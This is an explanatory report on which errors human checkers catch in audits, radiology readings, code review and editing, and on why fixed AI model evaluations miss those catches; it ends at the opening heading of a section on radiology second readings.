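# What human checkers catch in accounting, radiology, code review and editing that AI evaluations miss

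## What human checking does and what a model evaluation scores

Several people usually see professional work before anyone relies on it. A manager reads a junior accountant's figures, a second engineer reads the code, and an editor reads the article. A check is any step at which a person or a program could notice an error before the work goes into use. Some checks are official procedures, but many are just a colleague saying that a number looks odd.

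AI systems now write many of the first drafts, and their developers and buyers judge them largely by model evaluations, which give a system set tasks and score its answers by a fixed rule. The score measures the draft but not what human checkers would have caught in it, so it stays the same if they stop checking. How much this matters depends on which errors only people catch, and accounting, radiology, software and publishing have each produced some evidence on that.

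### Four workflows

In an audit, an outside firm examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on them. Junior staff test samples of transactions, senior staff review the tests, and the engagement partner is responsible for the whole audit. *AS 1201*, the supervision standard of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, requires reviewers to evaluate whether the team did and documented the work, and whether the results support the conclusions, before the firm releases its report. The PCAOB's *AS 1220* requires a further reviewer to evaluate the team's significant judgments, partly by talking to the team. The monthly close of the books is a smaller process inside the company. A bookkeeper reconciles the accounts and estimates bills that have not arrived, and a controller compares the result with last month and the budget before managers get it. Partners and controllers may also know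 things that are not in the file. The partner may remember last year's argument about inventory, and the controller may know that the company shut a warehouse in May.

A radiology reading starts with a request from the patient's doctor. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* calls for the request to include the relevant symptoms and suggests adding a specific question. A technologist takes the images. The radiologist interprets them, compares them with any earlier scans, and proofreads a final report. The referring doctor, who has examined the patient and may know of an operation that the request left out, reads the report last and provides another check. That check is uneven. *Radiology report*, a survey of referring physicians, found that 92.9% trusted the radiologist's opinion only partially, but only 55.7% read the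 reports in full.

In code review, an engineer proposes a change to a program, often as a pull request, and another engineer reads it before it joins the shared code. Google requires this for almost every change. Reviewers comment and the author revises until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". A change needs three approvals, though one person may give them all: that the code is correct and comprehensible, that it suits its part of the codebase, and that it follows the accepted style of its programming language. The second approval comes from an owner of that part of the code, who asks, among other things, whether the team's current members have the expertise to maintain the change. Google considers understandable code the main benefit of review, ahead of finding bugs, because engineers read code far more often than they write it.

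Editing is less standardized. One editor judges whether the piece works, a copy editor checks language and consistency, and some publications add a fact-checker who calls the sources. At a scholarly journal, a few researchers in the field read the manuscript and advise an editor, who decides whether to publish it. Much of what these readers contribute comes from memory. An editor may recall that the magazine ran the same anecdote in the spring, or a peer reviewer may have once tried the method and been unable to get it to work on small samples.

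### Formal and informal checks

A formal check is required, follows a set procedure and leaves a record. Examples include a test suite that runs on every code change and an auditor's letter asking a bank to confirm a balance. An informal check has no set procedure and depends on a person's attention and knowledge. One example from medicine is the "curbside" consult, which *From Hallway Chats to Best Practice* (Gwiazdon and Stead, 2026) defines as a question that a specialist answers without seeing the patient. A single step can include both kinds. Google requires and records a reviewer's approval of code changes, but no procedure requires the reviewer to ask why a new billing function ignores refunds.

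An audit file shows that work was reviewed, but it may not show which errors the reviewer caught. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025) requires auditors to record who did the work, who reviewed it and when, clearly enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to follow. They must also document discussions of significant matters. They need not keep superseded drafts, notes of preliminary thinking, or earlier copies of documents they have since corrected, and the Council accepts that nobody can document every judgment. Suppose a senior auditor notices that a schedule uses the wrong exchange rate, and a junior fixes it. The file then holds a correct schedule and a note that the senior reviewed it, just as it would if the schedule had been right from the start.

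In software, review tools may not record problems that a colleague catches while the code is being written or in conversation. *Code Review practices*, a copy of Google's guide for engineers, treats code that someone wrote in a pair with a qualified colleague as already reviewed, so whatever the colleague noticed while pairing never becomes a review comment. MIT Open Learning's *Code Review*, a team handbook, tells reviewers to take discussions offline when they turn too philosophical, and to talk to the author before proposing a complex alternative.

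When radiologists give a second opinion, often the only written record is a note by the doctor who asked for it. *Curbside consults* (2019) reports a survey of radiologists at US academic centres, which got 80 responses, a quarter of those asked. Of the facilities, 92% offered second readings of scans from other hospitals, but only 23% wrote reports on them. *Standardizing Workflow, Patient Care, and Reimbursement for Radiology Second Opinions* (Dhamija, Crain and colleagues, 2025) describes how radiologists at Ohio State University used to give these opinions by phone or in the reading room, and the clinical team wrote down its own version, sometimes incorrectly. After the department introduced a formal order in August 2021, its database also recorded why some requests went unfulfilled.

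Informal checks can be poor ones. The American College of Radiology warns that radiologists may give informal opinions in poor viewing conditions, without earlier scans or an adequate history. An opinion given in a corridor also leaves little trace, even if it is confident and wrong. Errors caught informally can still be counted. In 1982, researchers traced errors found in audits back to whatever had first signalled them, including conversations with the client.

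### What an evaluation holds fixed

Evaluators want results they can compare across models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, therefore recommends the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. To get a stable score, the evaluator also treats as settled three things that are often in doubt at work: that the task is the right one to do, that the inputs belong to the right case, and that the scoring rule covers everything that makes an answer good.

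GDPval, OpenAI's test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, is more realistic than most, but its score still measures what a model does after people have checked the task and the inputs. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) put the full context of each task into the prompt and left out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge or on communication between people. Each task also went through an average of five human reviews before it entered the test. When the team cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, dropping hints such as where in the files to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. GPT-5 is a 2025 model and newer ones may cope better with thin instructions, but the experiment shows that part of the score depended on the prompt writer's work.

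GDPval does better on the third assumption because its main score comes from professionals who compare a model's work with a human's without being told which is which. The assumption is less safe for automatic scoring. The International Network warns that deciding to automate pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can readily score, and it recommends validating automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. The gap between the two can be wide in code, where METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that project maintainers would not accept roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

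Evaluators know this. NIST, the US standards institute, says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that such tests are common and suit organisations short of time or expertise, but cannot meet every objective. An evaluator could also relax the assumptions, for instance by putting another patient's scan in the folder and scoring whether the model flags it.

### Six types of error

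This report sorts problems into six types, which are its own and not an established classification. A wrong input means the work uses the wrong file, version or case, even if it is otherwise sound. A wrong task means the work answers a question nobody needed answered. An omission leaves out something the user needed. An error that is implausible in context looks fine on the page but odd to anyone who knows the case. Work that is hard to maintain or use later does its job now but causes trouble for the next person. A plain slip is a small, local mistake that a careful reader could find without special knowledge.

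| Error type | Audit or monthly close | Radiology reading | Code review | Editing or peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | Bank statement of a sister company | Old scan, although a newer one exists | Fix written for an outdated version of the program | Corrections made to last week's draft |
| Wrong task | Tests of a control the company no longer uses | Second opinion on a study that was not indicated | Repair of a fault that did not cause the complaint | Line edits on a chapter the author has cut |
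| Omission | Unbilled December repairs left out | Nodule at the edge of the image left out | No handling of an empty file | No reply from the person accused |
| Implausible in context | Heating costs that halve in January | Normal gallbladder in a patient who no longer has one | Loading every customer record at once, in a system with millions | Quotation from a meeting the speaker missed |
| Hard to maintain or use later | Typed-in totals where formulas belong | Main finding buried in a long paragraph | Working code that only its author can follow | Terms that change from chapter to chapter |
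| Plain slip | Two digits swapped | "Left" for "right" | Loop that stops one step early | Misspelled name |

Two of the radiology entries come from Ohio State. While the department completed 617 second opinions, Dhamija and colleagues counted 13 reasons for not providing one. Four were incomplete images and four were a missing clinical question. One request concerned a very old scan when a more recent one existed, and another concerned a study that was not indicated. An AI system could get full marks for describing the old scan accurately, even though there was a newer one to read.

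The types overlap, so an error's type depends on what the checker had to know to catch it. Swapped digits are a plain slip, but if they turn a heating bill of 1,900 into 9,100, the controller may notice that the amount is implausible without opening the invoice.

Evaluations best cover simple slips and omissions that the scoring rule lists. They can also cover maintainability if someone writes a workable rule for it. They usually miss wrong inputs and wrong tasks because the evaluator removed them before the test began. Results that are implausible in context are harder to classify. Some of that context exists only in people's heads, but an AI system with access to five years of accounts might notice an implausible heating bill sooner than a tired controller would.

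### Catch rate, escaped errors and unique catches

A check's catch rate is the share of the errors present that it finds. An escaped error passes every check and reaches the user. A unique catch is an error that one check finds and no other check in the workflow would have found.

In an invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Automatic tests catch 60 of the errors (60%). The other 940 outputs go to a human reviewer, who catches 24 of the remaining 40 errors (also 60%) and misses 16. If the company drops the reviewer, all 40 go undetected, two and a half times as many. If the same tests are used to evaluate the model, and they never fail a good output, the model scores 94% with or without the reviewer.

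Dropping the reviewer lets 24 more errors through, which is the number of unique catches. The catch rate alone would not have given that figure. Suppose another reviewer reads all 1,000 outputs and finds 60 of the 100 errors, but the tests also catch 58 of those 60. Dropping this reviewer lets only 2 more errors through. Unique catches also depend on the other reviewers. If two reviewers would each catch the same 24 errors, neither has a unique catch, and the company can drop either one without letting more errors through. The 24 errors get through only if it drops both.

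A reviewer can also keep approving work but stop catching errors. Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, describe experts who receive AI-written documents for "sanity checks" and sometimes "let it go" because they cannot keep up with the volume. If the reviewer in the example approved everything unread, 40 errors would get through and the log would still list 940 completed reviews.

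If a model improves enough, fewer errors can also escape after the human check is removed than before. Suppose a better model makes 20 errors instead of 100, and tests still catch 60% of them. Then 8 errors escape without a reviewer, half as many as escaped with the old model and a reviewer.

In a real workplace, nobody would know that there were 100 errors. Even with perfect records, a workplace would know about the 84 it caught and would learn of the other 16 only from users, if at all. Accounting research has the same problem. Caster, Massey and Wright point out in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* that earlier studies relied mainly on errors that auditors had detected and assumed that these accurately reflected the errors that exist. Such records can show what auditors found and how, but they can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

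## Audit records of how errors came to light

Hylas and Ashton (1982), in *Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors*, collected auditors' reports of what first signalled each of 281 errors and what seemed to have caused it. The errors came from the audits of 152 companies, and each required an adjustment, which is a correction to the financial statements.

### What first signalled the errors

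Analytical review, discussions with the client and expectations from prior years together signalled 45.6% of the errors. In analytical review, an auditor compares figures with last year's, with the budget or with each other. If sales rise by 10% and shipping costs fall, the auditor asks why. Discussions with the client include planned interviews and casual conversation, in which a warehouse manager might mention that a customer has returned a large order. Expectations from prior years lead auditors to look again for errors they found in earlier audits.

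Tests of detail, in which auditors examine individual entries and balances, signalled another 47.3% of the errors. Auditors trace a recorded sale to its invoice and delivery note, redo a depreciation calculation, or work through the reconciliation between the ledger and the bank statement. They use two other procedures to find evidence outside the books. They write to a bank or customer to confirm a balance, and they physically inspect assets such as stock. These two procedures together signalled only 2.9% of the errors, or about eight.

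The first three procedures did even better on large errors, finding 54.9% of them, against 35.3% for tests of detail. This is striking because talking to people and comparing balances costs much less than going through invoices.

Not all of this checking was informal. US auditing standards already covered analytical review, and an auditor can compare this year's balances with last year's by a set procedure and record the work on a worksheet. Excluding analytical review lowers the total from 45.6% to 18.5% of all errors, and from 54.9% to 24.4% of large ones. Auditors found the remaining 18.5%, about 52 errors, through conversations and knowledge of earlier audits. This is still only a rough measure of informal checking, because some auditors ask their questions from a checklist, and some who are matching invoices notice problems that the test was not meant to find.

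A signal is also only the first step in finding an error. Researchers call the three procedures "attention-directing" because they point to something unusual, which auditors then investigate with other, often more detailed procedures. If the warehouse manager mentions the returned order, somebody still has to find the paperwork and work out the amount.

### An error in books that balance

An invented example shows how an expectation from a prior year can work. A distributor pays about $40,000 a month to a haulier, which sends each bill a few weeks late. Last year the auditors found that the distributor had left the December bill out of its accounts. This year the ledger shows freight costs of $478,000, close to last year's corrected total of $480,000, and nothing owed to the haulier at year end.

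A company's books balance even though its December freight bill is missing, because double-entry bookkeeping records a purchase on credit as both a cost and a debt, and the bill is missing from both. Comparing total freight costs with last year's does not reveal the error, because the company shipped more goods this year and the extra cost hides the missing month. Sampling the recorded freight bills would not find it either, since the missing bill is not in the ledger. But an auditor who remembers last year's problem asks to see the bills that came in January, and finds one of $43,000 for December deliveries. Recording it adds $43,000 to costs and to debts, and lowers profit by the same amount.

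Auditors often go through payments made after the year end to look for costs that belong to the old year, and that test of detail would probably have found the bill anyway. But the auditor who remembered found it first, so Hylas and Ashton's method would credit the expectation.

### What the percentages can support

This problem affects the whole count. Auditors tend to compare balances and talk to the client early, partly to plan the rest of their work, so these steps get credit for errors that later tests might have caught. The three procedures were the first to signal about 128 errors, and anywhere from none to all of these could be errors that no other procedure would have caught. But if the conversations and comparisons came first, they had already missed any error that a test of detail signalled. The study is therefore better evidence that auditors need tests of detail than that they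 need the conversations, although the two percentages are nearly equal.

When Hylas presented the results at a University of Kansas symposium, the accounting researcher William Messier replied that the study had no information on the companies' internal controls, the procedures they use to prevent and catch their own errors (*Discussant's Response to Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors*, 1982). Analytical review may have worked well in itself, or it may have worked because the auditors knew from experience which controls were weak. In the second case, a newcomer making the same comparisons would find less.

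Hylas and Ashton found that documents from outside a company were no more likely to expose errors than documents from inside it. Messier also argued that this finding means little without knowing how many of each the auditors had examined. The same problem applies to the 2.9% from confirmation and physical inspection, which could be low because the procedures were weak or because auditors applied them to only a few accounts.

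Separate evidence shows that confirmation misses many errors. Caster and colleagues review five studies in which researchers put errors into customers' balances, sent out confirmation letters and counted the replies that reported the errors. In one study, customers reported only 47% of them. Across the studies, customers were more likely to report a balance that was too high than one that was too low, although equal numbers of both had been planted. Customers have an obvious reason to complain about owing too much. Auditors' records may therefore make overstated balances look more common than they are.

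Despite these doubts, Messier thought the results were useful. Accountants sell a cheaper service than an audit, called a review, that relies mainly on questions and analytical comparisons. Some accountants had told Messier that they did not trust these methods and did nearly as much work on a review as on an audit. Messier thought the 1982 figures should relieve some of their fears.

### Later counts

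Studies from the next few years had broadly similar results. *Identifying Audit Adjustments with Attention-Directing Procedures* (Wright and Ashton, 1989) examined 368 proposed adjustments from 186 audits by one of the large US firms. The same three procedures signalled about half of them, and auditors found many by simply comparing balances with the previous year's. Caster and colleagues also consider a 1986 study by Kreutzfeldt and Wallace, and report that the three procedures signalled at least a third of the adjustments in each of the three studies. They single out casual conversation as a fruitful kind of client inquiry. They also describe a 1994 study by Bell and Knechel of 28 insurance company audits, in which analytical procedures and client inquiry uncovered more than 56% of 259 errors.

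*Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology* (Austen, Eilifsen and Messier, 2003), a Norwegian study, is the exception. It applied Wright and Ashton's categories to 58 audits by six firms of 1997 accounts. The audit teams reported on up to five of the largest errors in each audit, 240 in all. Attention-directing procedures signalled only 28.9% of these errors, and tests of detail signalled 61.9%.

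| What first signalled the error | Hylas and Ashton | Wright and Ashton | Austen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical review | 27.1% | 15.5% | 7.8% |
| Client discussions and prior-year expectations | 18.5% | 34.8% | 21.1% |
| All three attention-directing procedures | 45.6% | 50.3% | 28.9% |
| Tests of detail | 47.3% | 47.5% | 61.9% |
| Confirmation and physical inspection | 2.9% | Not reported | 8.2% |

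The Norwegian result is less of a reversal than it looks. The share of errors signalled by analytical review fell sharply, but client discussions and prior-year expectations together still signalled a slightly larger share than in 1982. Between the two later studies, the share from client discussions rose only slightly, from 13.3% to 14.2%, while the share from prior-year expectations dropped from 21.5% to 6.9%.

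Austen and colleagues suggest that auditors did more tests of detail because they thought these were more effective or efficient than relying on the controls in clients' computer systems. Computers do not seem to have changed the results directly, since attention-directing procedures and tests of detail were just as likely to identify errors in computerized processes as in others. The two studies also differ in country, decade and number of audit firms, and any of these differences might explain part of the gap. Wright and Ashton found that procedures using a company's own accounting data worked better where its controls were strong, and that evidence from outside the accounting records signalled relatively more errors where controls were weak.

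So a procedure's share partly reflects where auditors put their effort, and 45.6% should not be treated as a constant. These figures are also limited evidence about audits today, when some firms use AI tools. More recent research has had other aims. Luo (2011), in *Are Audit Programs Responsive to Audit Risk?*, recorded the nature and size of the five most important errors from the audits of 113 clients of ten Chinese firms, but not what had signalled them.

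In the Norwegian audits, about 35% of the detected errors stayed in the accounts because the auditors waived them. The waived errors averaged about $137,000, compared with $281,000 for those that led to corrections. Clients caught errors too, and had requested the correction of 180 of the 717 misstatements that the auditors listed.

### Fraud and other errors that auditors did not find

These counts leave out errors that nobody found. Fraud is probably undercounted the most, because the person responsible is trying to hide it. The auditors in Hylas and Ashton's study judged only 10 of the 281 errors intentional, and Messier warned against relying on this low figure because ordinary audit procedures may not expose deliberate manipulation.

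*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate is based on the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, after which its former clients came under extra scrutiny and frauds already under way were more likely to be discovered. The fraction does not carry over to honest mistakes, which nobody is concealing, but it shows how incomplete a record of detected cases can be.

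Frauds that are discovered often come to light because somebody reports them. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers. Tips first exposed 43% of them, compared with 15% for internal audit and 13% for management review. Employees gave 55% of the tips, and many others came from customers and vendors. Of the victims, 83% had outside auditors for their financial statements. In 39% of cases the fraudster had created false paper documents. These can defeat a test of detail, because an auditor who compares a false entry with a false invoice will find that they agree.

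Organisations can give people who notice fraud a formal way to report it. In organisations with a hotline or similar channel, the typical fraud lasted 11 months and cost $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 elsewhere. The organisations with a channel may also have been better run in other ways, so the channel may not explain the whole difference.

### Which types of error the auditors found

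Hylas and Ashton traced many errors to client staff who were inexperienced or knew too little accounting. Staff turnover, time pressure and carelessness also contributed. Cut-off and accrual problems, which means putting a transaction in the wrong year or failing to record a cost before its bill arrives, were another important cause.

Some causes correspond roughly to error types. Cut-off and accrual errors, which made up 18.6% of Wright and Ashton's cases and 11.0% of the Norwegian ones, include omissions like the haulier's bill. Mechanical errors (12.9% and 10.0%) are mostly plain slips. Errors of judgment (20.1% and 15.4%) will often be implausible in context, as when a company expects full payment from a customer that everyone in the trade knows to be failing. Together, these causes cover about half of the earlier cases and just over a third of the Norwegian ones. The other main categories,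 such as insufficient accounting knowledge and inadequate follow-up, explain why an error happened but not what it looked like.

The Norwegian auditors attributed only 0.8% of errors to incorrect data in a document exchanged with another party, so wrong inputs hardly appear in these records. Work that did the wrong task or is hard to maintain does not appear at all, because the researchers counted only misstatements in the accounts. A spreadsheet whose formulas only its author can follow does not count as an error if its total is right.

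The mix may also change as companies automate. In US data from 1988, auditors linked 39.7% of errors to data that someone had determined or calculated incorrectly by hand. In the Norwegian audits the figure was 7.8%, while the share linked to missing controls had roughly doubled, to 47.3%. Cut-off errors may be harder to eliminate. Wright and Wright (1996) found that routine errors became more frequent as controls weakened, but cut-off errors were fairly common whether controls were weak or strong.

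Austen and colleagues tabulated procedures and causes separately, so their tables don't show which procedure catches which type of error. The haulier example suggests that conversation and memory should help most with omissions, because an auditor cannot find a missing entry by reading the ledger, but that idea cannot be tested with these tables.

A model evaluation could test some of these methods. Analytical review would be the easiest, since an evaluator can put two years of balances in a prompt and plant an odd one. To test prior-year expectations, the evaluator would also have to supply last year's adjustments. Client discussions are harder to test, because a person or another program would have to play the warehouse manager, who knows about the returned order but mentions it only if it happens to come up.

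## Code review records of which defects reviewers report

Audit counts leave out work that is hard to maintain, but this is the most common complaint in code review. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) examined reviews at a company that makes engineering design software and in a university course. It counted as a defect anything the review team agreed fell short of good quality. The company kept no detailed record of what its reviewers found, so Mäntylä sat in on nine review meetings and recorded them, which yielded 388 defects. The students' logs from 23 reviews yielded another 371. About 75% of the defects did not affect the program's visible behavior.

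### Functional and evolvability defects

This invented Python function works out a shop's average delivery time:

```python
def calc(d):
    t = 0
    for x in d:
        t = t + x
    return t / len(d)
```

Given delivery times of 2, 3 and 4 days, it correctly returns 3. But if the shop has made no deliveries yet, the function divides by zero and the program crashes. This is a functional defect, meaning one that may make the program fail when it runs. The names are an evolvability defect. Nothing about `calc` or `d` tells the next programmer that the function averages delivery times, although the computer gets the same result whatever the names are. A reviewer might ask for this version:

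```python
def average_delivery_days(deliveries):
    if not deliveries:
        return None
    return sum(deliveries) / len(deliveries)
```

A test with an empty list would expose the crash, but no test of the program's behaviour would expose the bad names. Mäntylä and Lassenius divide both kinds of defect into classes:

| Kind | Class | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Resource | `open("orders.txt")`, and nothing closes the file |
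| Functional | Check | `t / len(d)` with no test for an empty list |
| Functional | Interface | `send(text, address)` when the function expects the address first |
| Functional | Logic | `if age > 18` when 18-year-olds also qualify |
| Functional | Timing | Two threads run `stock = stock - 1` at the same moment |
| Functional | Support | Settings that load the wrong version of a library |
| Functional | Larger defect | An export feature that works for only some customers |
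| Evolvability | Documentation | `calc(d)` as the name of the function above |
| Evolvability | Visual representation | No blank lines between unrelated steps |
| Evolvability | Structure: organization | The same ten lines of code in two functions |
| Evolvability | Structure: solution approach | A handwritten loop where `sum(d)` would do |

Not counting false alarms, evolvability defects made up 77% of the company's total and 85% of the students'. At the company, more than half of them were structural. Finding solution-approach defects depends most on the reviewer's skill and experience, because the reviewer has to think of a better way to do the job. Neither group found any timing or support defects.

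These shares depend on how the code was checked before the review. The company's programmers had tried out their code and the students had run automated tests, so some functional defects were already gone. In other studies, reviewers who read uncompiled code found many syntax errors. The students may also have listed more minor points than usual because their logs counted towards their grades.

Some evolvability defects are trivial, but others slow down later work. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment on two systems that did the same thing. Programmers took 28% longer to add features to the less well-structured system and 36% longer to fix its errors. An evaluation that scores code only by running tests cannot detect these delays, which may partly explain why maintainers reject so much AI code that passes.

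### Open-source projects and Microsoft

Programmers do not always make the changes a reviewer asks for, so Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, compared the code programmers submitted with the code the project finally accepted. Of more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review code, they found only two that consistently did. One makes a tool for monitoring software quality, and the other makes software for simulating molecules.

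Beller and colleagues classified more than 1,400 changes made during review, and again about three quarters concerned maintainability. Depending on the sample, programmers and reviewers dropped 7% to 35% of review comments without changing the code, and 10% to 22% of the changes did not follow from any recorded comment. Developers on the first project said that programmers had nearly always made these changes on their own initiative. Programmers did so only in tasks where a reviewer had also prompted a change, so a reviewer's comment may lead them to reread their work and find other problems.

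Reviewers at Microsoft found fewer defects than their colleagues expected. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers, 44% of whom ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. The two researchers also sorted 570 review comments by hand. Only 78 (14%) concerned defects, while 165 (29%) suggested improvements such as removing unused code. Most of the defects were small logic errors, and only five concerned security. Questions and answers about the purpose of a change were the second most common category. They are probably overrepresented, because the sample included only discussions with at least two comments, which excluded remarks that nobody answered.

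Reviewers also learn the code by reading it. All but one of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed gave this as a reason for review, and one manager wanted "backup developers" for parts of the code that only one or two experts understood. The evidence for this learning is mostly what people said, as only 12 of the 570 comments explicitly passed on knowledge. In the survey, 82% said that reviewers who already know the files give different feedback, and some said that these reviewers are more likely to find subtle defects. So a team that stops reviewing could become worse at catching errors over time, even if its reviewers were finding few bugs when it stopped.

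### Does review find bugs?

In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford of Microsoft report that only about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect, while at least half concern maintainability. Despite the title, they claim only that reviews "often" fail to find functional defects that should block a change. They argue that companies should use review more selectively. Developers spend an average of six hours a week on it, and the median wait for all the necessary approvals is about 24 hours. Czerwonka returns to the subject in a book chapter, *Code reviews are not for finding defects*.

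Warne (2021), in *On Code Reviews*, reports finding outright bugs only once or twice a year, but still considers reviews useful. Warne counts something as a bug only if it makes the program do the wrong thing, which excludes missing tests and misleading log messages.

*Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a reply on the programming blog Entropic Thoughts, points out that 15% is the share of review comments that identify bugs, so it doesn't measure what fraction of the bugs reviewers catch. If reviewers write 100 comments and 15 of them identify real bugs, they have caught 75% of the bugs in code that contained 20, but 10% in code that contained 150. The share would fall if the reviewers found the same 15 bugs but wrote more comments about names.

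The blog post adds that if reviews averaged four comments each, more than half of them would include a comment about a defect. That estimate is slightly too high. Reviews would average 0.6 such comments, but some would have two or more, so if the comments were distributed at random, about 48% of reviews would have at least one. That would still be a lot of possible defects for a process that supposedly does not find them.

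The post takes its catch rate from a 2003 book, which it cites as showing that review finds an additional 60% of defects for 15% more time. The post does not explain how anyone counted the defects that reviewers missed. Mäntylä and Lassenius mention several experiments that compared review with testing and counted only functional defects. Neither method was consistently better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers cannot find bugs.

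Collecting more comments would not settle the dispute, because comments don't record the defects reviewers missed. They also leave out what reviewers said elsewhere. Bacchelli and Bird report that reviewers went to talk to the programmer in person 20% to 40% of the time. The 15% figure is good evidence that reviewers write mostly about things other than bugs, but it doesn't show that they miss most bugs.

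Both sides agree that reviewers do better on code they know. Czerwonka and colleagues found that programmers considered 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code. The figure was about 67% by the third time the reviewer worked on it.

### What static analysis could have found

Static analysis tools, which many software teams use to inspect code without running it, could detect some of the concerns that human reviewers raise. In *Concerns identified in code review*, Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe sorted 417 concerns from reviews of seven open-source Java projects into 116 types. They judged that a program could have detected 38% of the concerns with no false alarms or misses, 22% with existing tools and another 16% with simple new rules.

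The most common concern was a stray space at the end of a line, which reviewers pointed out 22 times. Automated tools could have found all 61 concerns about the code's appearance, but only 2 of the 59 about logic and functionality and none of the 31 about design. A project that ran the existing tools first would therefore lose little by telling its reviewers to ignore spacing. It would still need reviewers to point out that a class is in the wrong part of the program. The sample contained no security concerns, which could mean that the code was safe or that the reviewers missed its weaknesses.

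Mehrpour and LaToza (2023), in *Can static analysis tools find more defects?*, concluded that static analysis could in principle detect 76% of 1,323 defects that reviewers had reported in about 400 projects, excluding documentation defects. They wrote down the rule that each defect broke, then judged whether some kind of static analysis could check that rule, even if no current tool did. In an earlier study that they cite, one popular tool found 16%.

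The 76% is an upper bound, and Mehrpour and LaToza call their approach optimistic. They worked out each rule from a comment by someone who had already identified the problem. In one case, a reviewer said that a function belonged in another file, and they turned this into a rule that any function using only its own inputs and other utility functions should go in a utility file. For a tool to catch the mistake, somebody on the project would have had to think of that rule beforehand. The two researchers also agreed only moderately when they separately judged which kind of tool could find a defect.

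To find the other 24% of defects, a tool would have to know what the code was for. Nearly half of these concerned maintainability, such as a variable name that misdescribed its contents. Others concerned what users needed. For instance, one reviewer thought the program should notify the user of important events, but nothing in the code showed which events were important. In this report's terms, that is an omission only someone who knows the users would notice.

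### What AI and human reviewers comment on

Language models can read names, comments and documentation, so they are not limited to fixed rules. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviewers in 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code, from 300 open-source projects. A language model classified the first comment in each conversation, and its labels closely matched a person's on a sample.

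More than 95% of the AI comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers also made many such comments, but 31% of their comments on human-written code, and 17% on AI-written code, were attempts to understand the code. One reviewer asked why a change removed a stand-in login from a test. Such a question can reveal that the task itself was wrong, because the programmer may realise that there was no good reason for the change.

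Programmers adopted 56.5% of the specific code changes that humans suggested, but only 16.6% of those that AI systems suggested. The AI systems made more than three times as many suggestions, so programmers adopted about 14,500 human suggestions and 14,600 AI ones. Adoption is a rough measure of quality, since a programmer may accept a bad suggestion or overlook a good one among dozens. The AI and human reviewers also mostly commented on different code.

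*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, though on instruction files rather than ordinary code. These files tell AI coding agents how to work on a project, for example which commands to run and which files to leave alone. They are written in plain language, so no standard test can show whether an instruction is true or necessary. The table gives some of the concerns reviewers raised, as shares of each group's comments.

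| Concern about the instruction file | Human comments | AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something the agent needs is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The content has no practical value | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| The rule or file should not exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| A command, path or link does not work | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| The file contradicts itself or another source | 4.5% | 11.6% |
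| Spelling, grammar or layout is poor | 2.8% | 19.0% |

Human reviewers concentrated on omissions and were almost the only ones to ask whether a rule should exist, which is close to asking whether someone did the wrong task. AI reviewers spent more of their comments on what this report calls plain slips, and may have caught more of them. Humans and AI systems both reviewed 139 pull requests that contained an AI-written instruction file. In 109 of these (78%), a human raised at least one substantive concern that the AI had missed. That figure does not measure how often the AI raised a valid concern that the humans had missed.

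Yang and colleagues also gave three AI coding agents the full project as it stood at the time of the review, and counted how many of 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised each agent found. Two people had already checked that the concerns were sound. OpenCode found 3.9% of them, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%, and the three together found 6.9%. In one case, a human reviewer pointed out that a file referred to a folder that did not exist, while OpenCode praised the file for describing the folder structure correctly.

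The agents may have scored low partly because of how they approached the job. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were brief dismissals that did not engage with the instructions. Most instruction files in the wider study came in a larger change, usually one that included code, which could also distract a reviewer from them. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may do better.

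AI reviewers do much better on code itself. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark on which single tools raised 20% to 32% of the concerns human reviewers had raised and four tools together raised 41.5%, and another on which the best tool scored 73% to 77%. Results vary this much between benchmarks, so the 3.9% should not be generalized to all AI code review. Lack of context can still be a problem with code. The survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) lists incorrect feedback from AI reviewers that did not account for relevant code or documentation outside the pull request.

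The test on instruction files also gave agents no credit for finding a real error that every human reviewer had missed. To count the errors that only humans or only agents caught, researchers would have to check the agents' additional comments as carefully as Yang and colleagues checked the human ones.

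## Second readings of medical scans and editing before publication

Radiology and publishing often leave records of the same work before and after a check. A hospital may have two radiologists' reports on one scan, and a university archive may have a manuscript from before a journal's copy editor corrected it. Comparing the two versions shows what the check changed, but not whether the change was right.

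### How often a second reading changes the report

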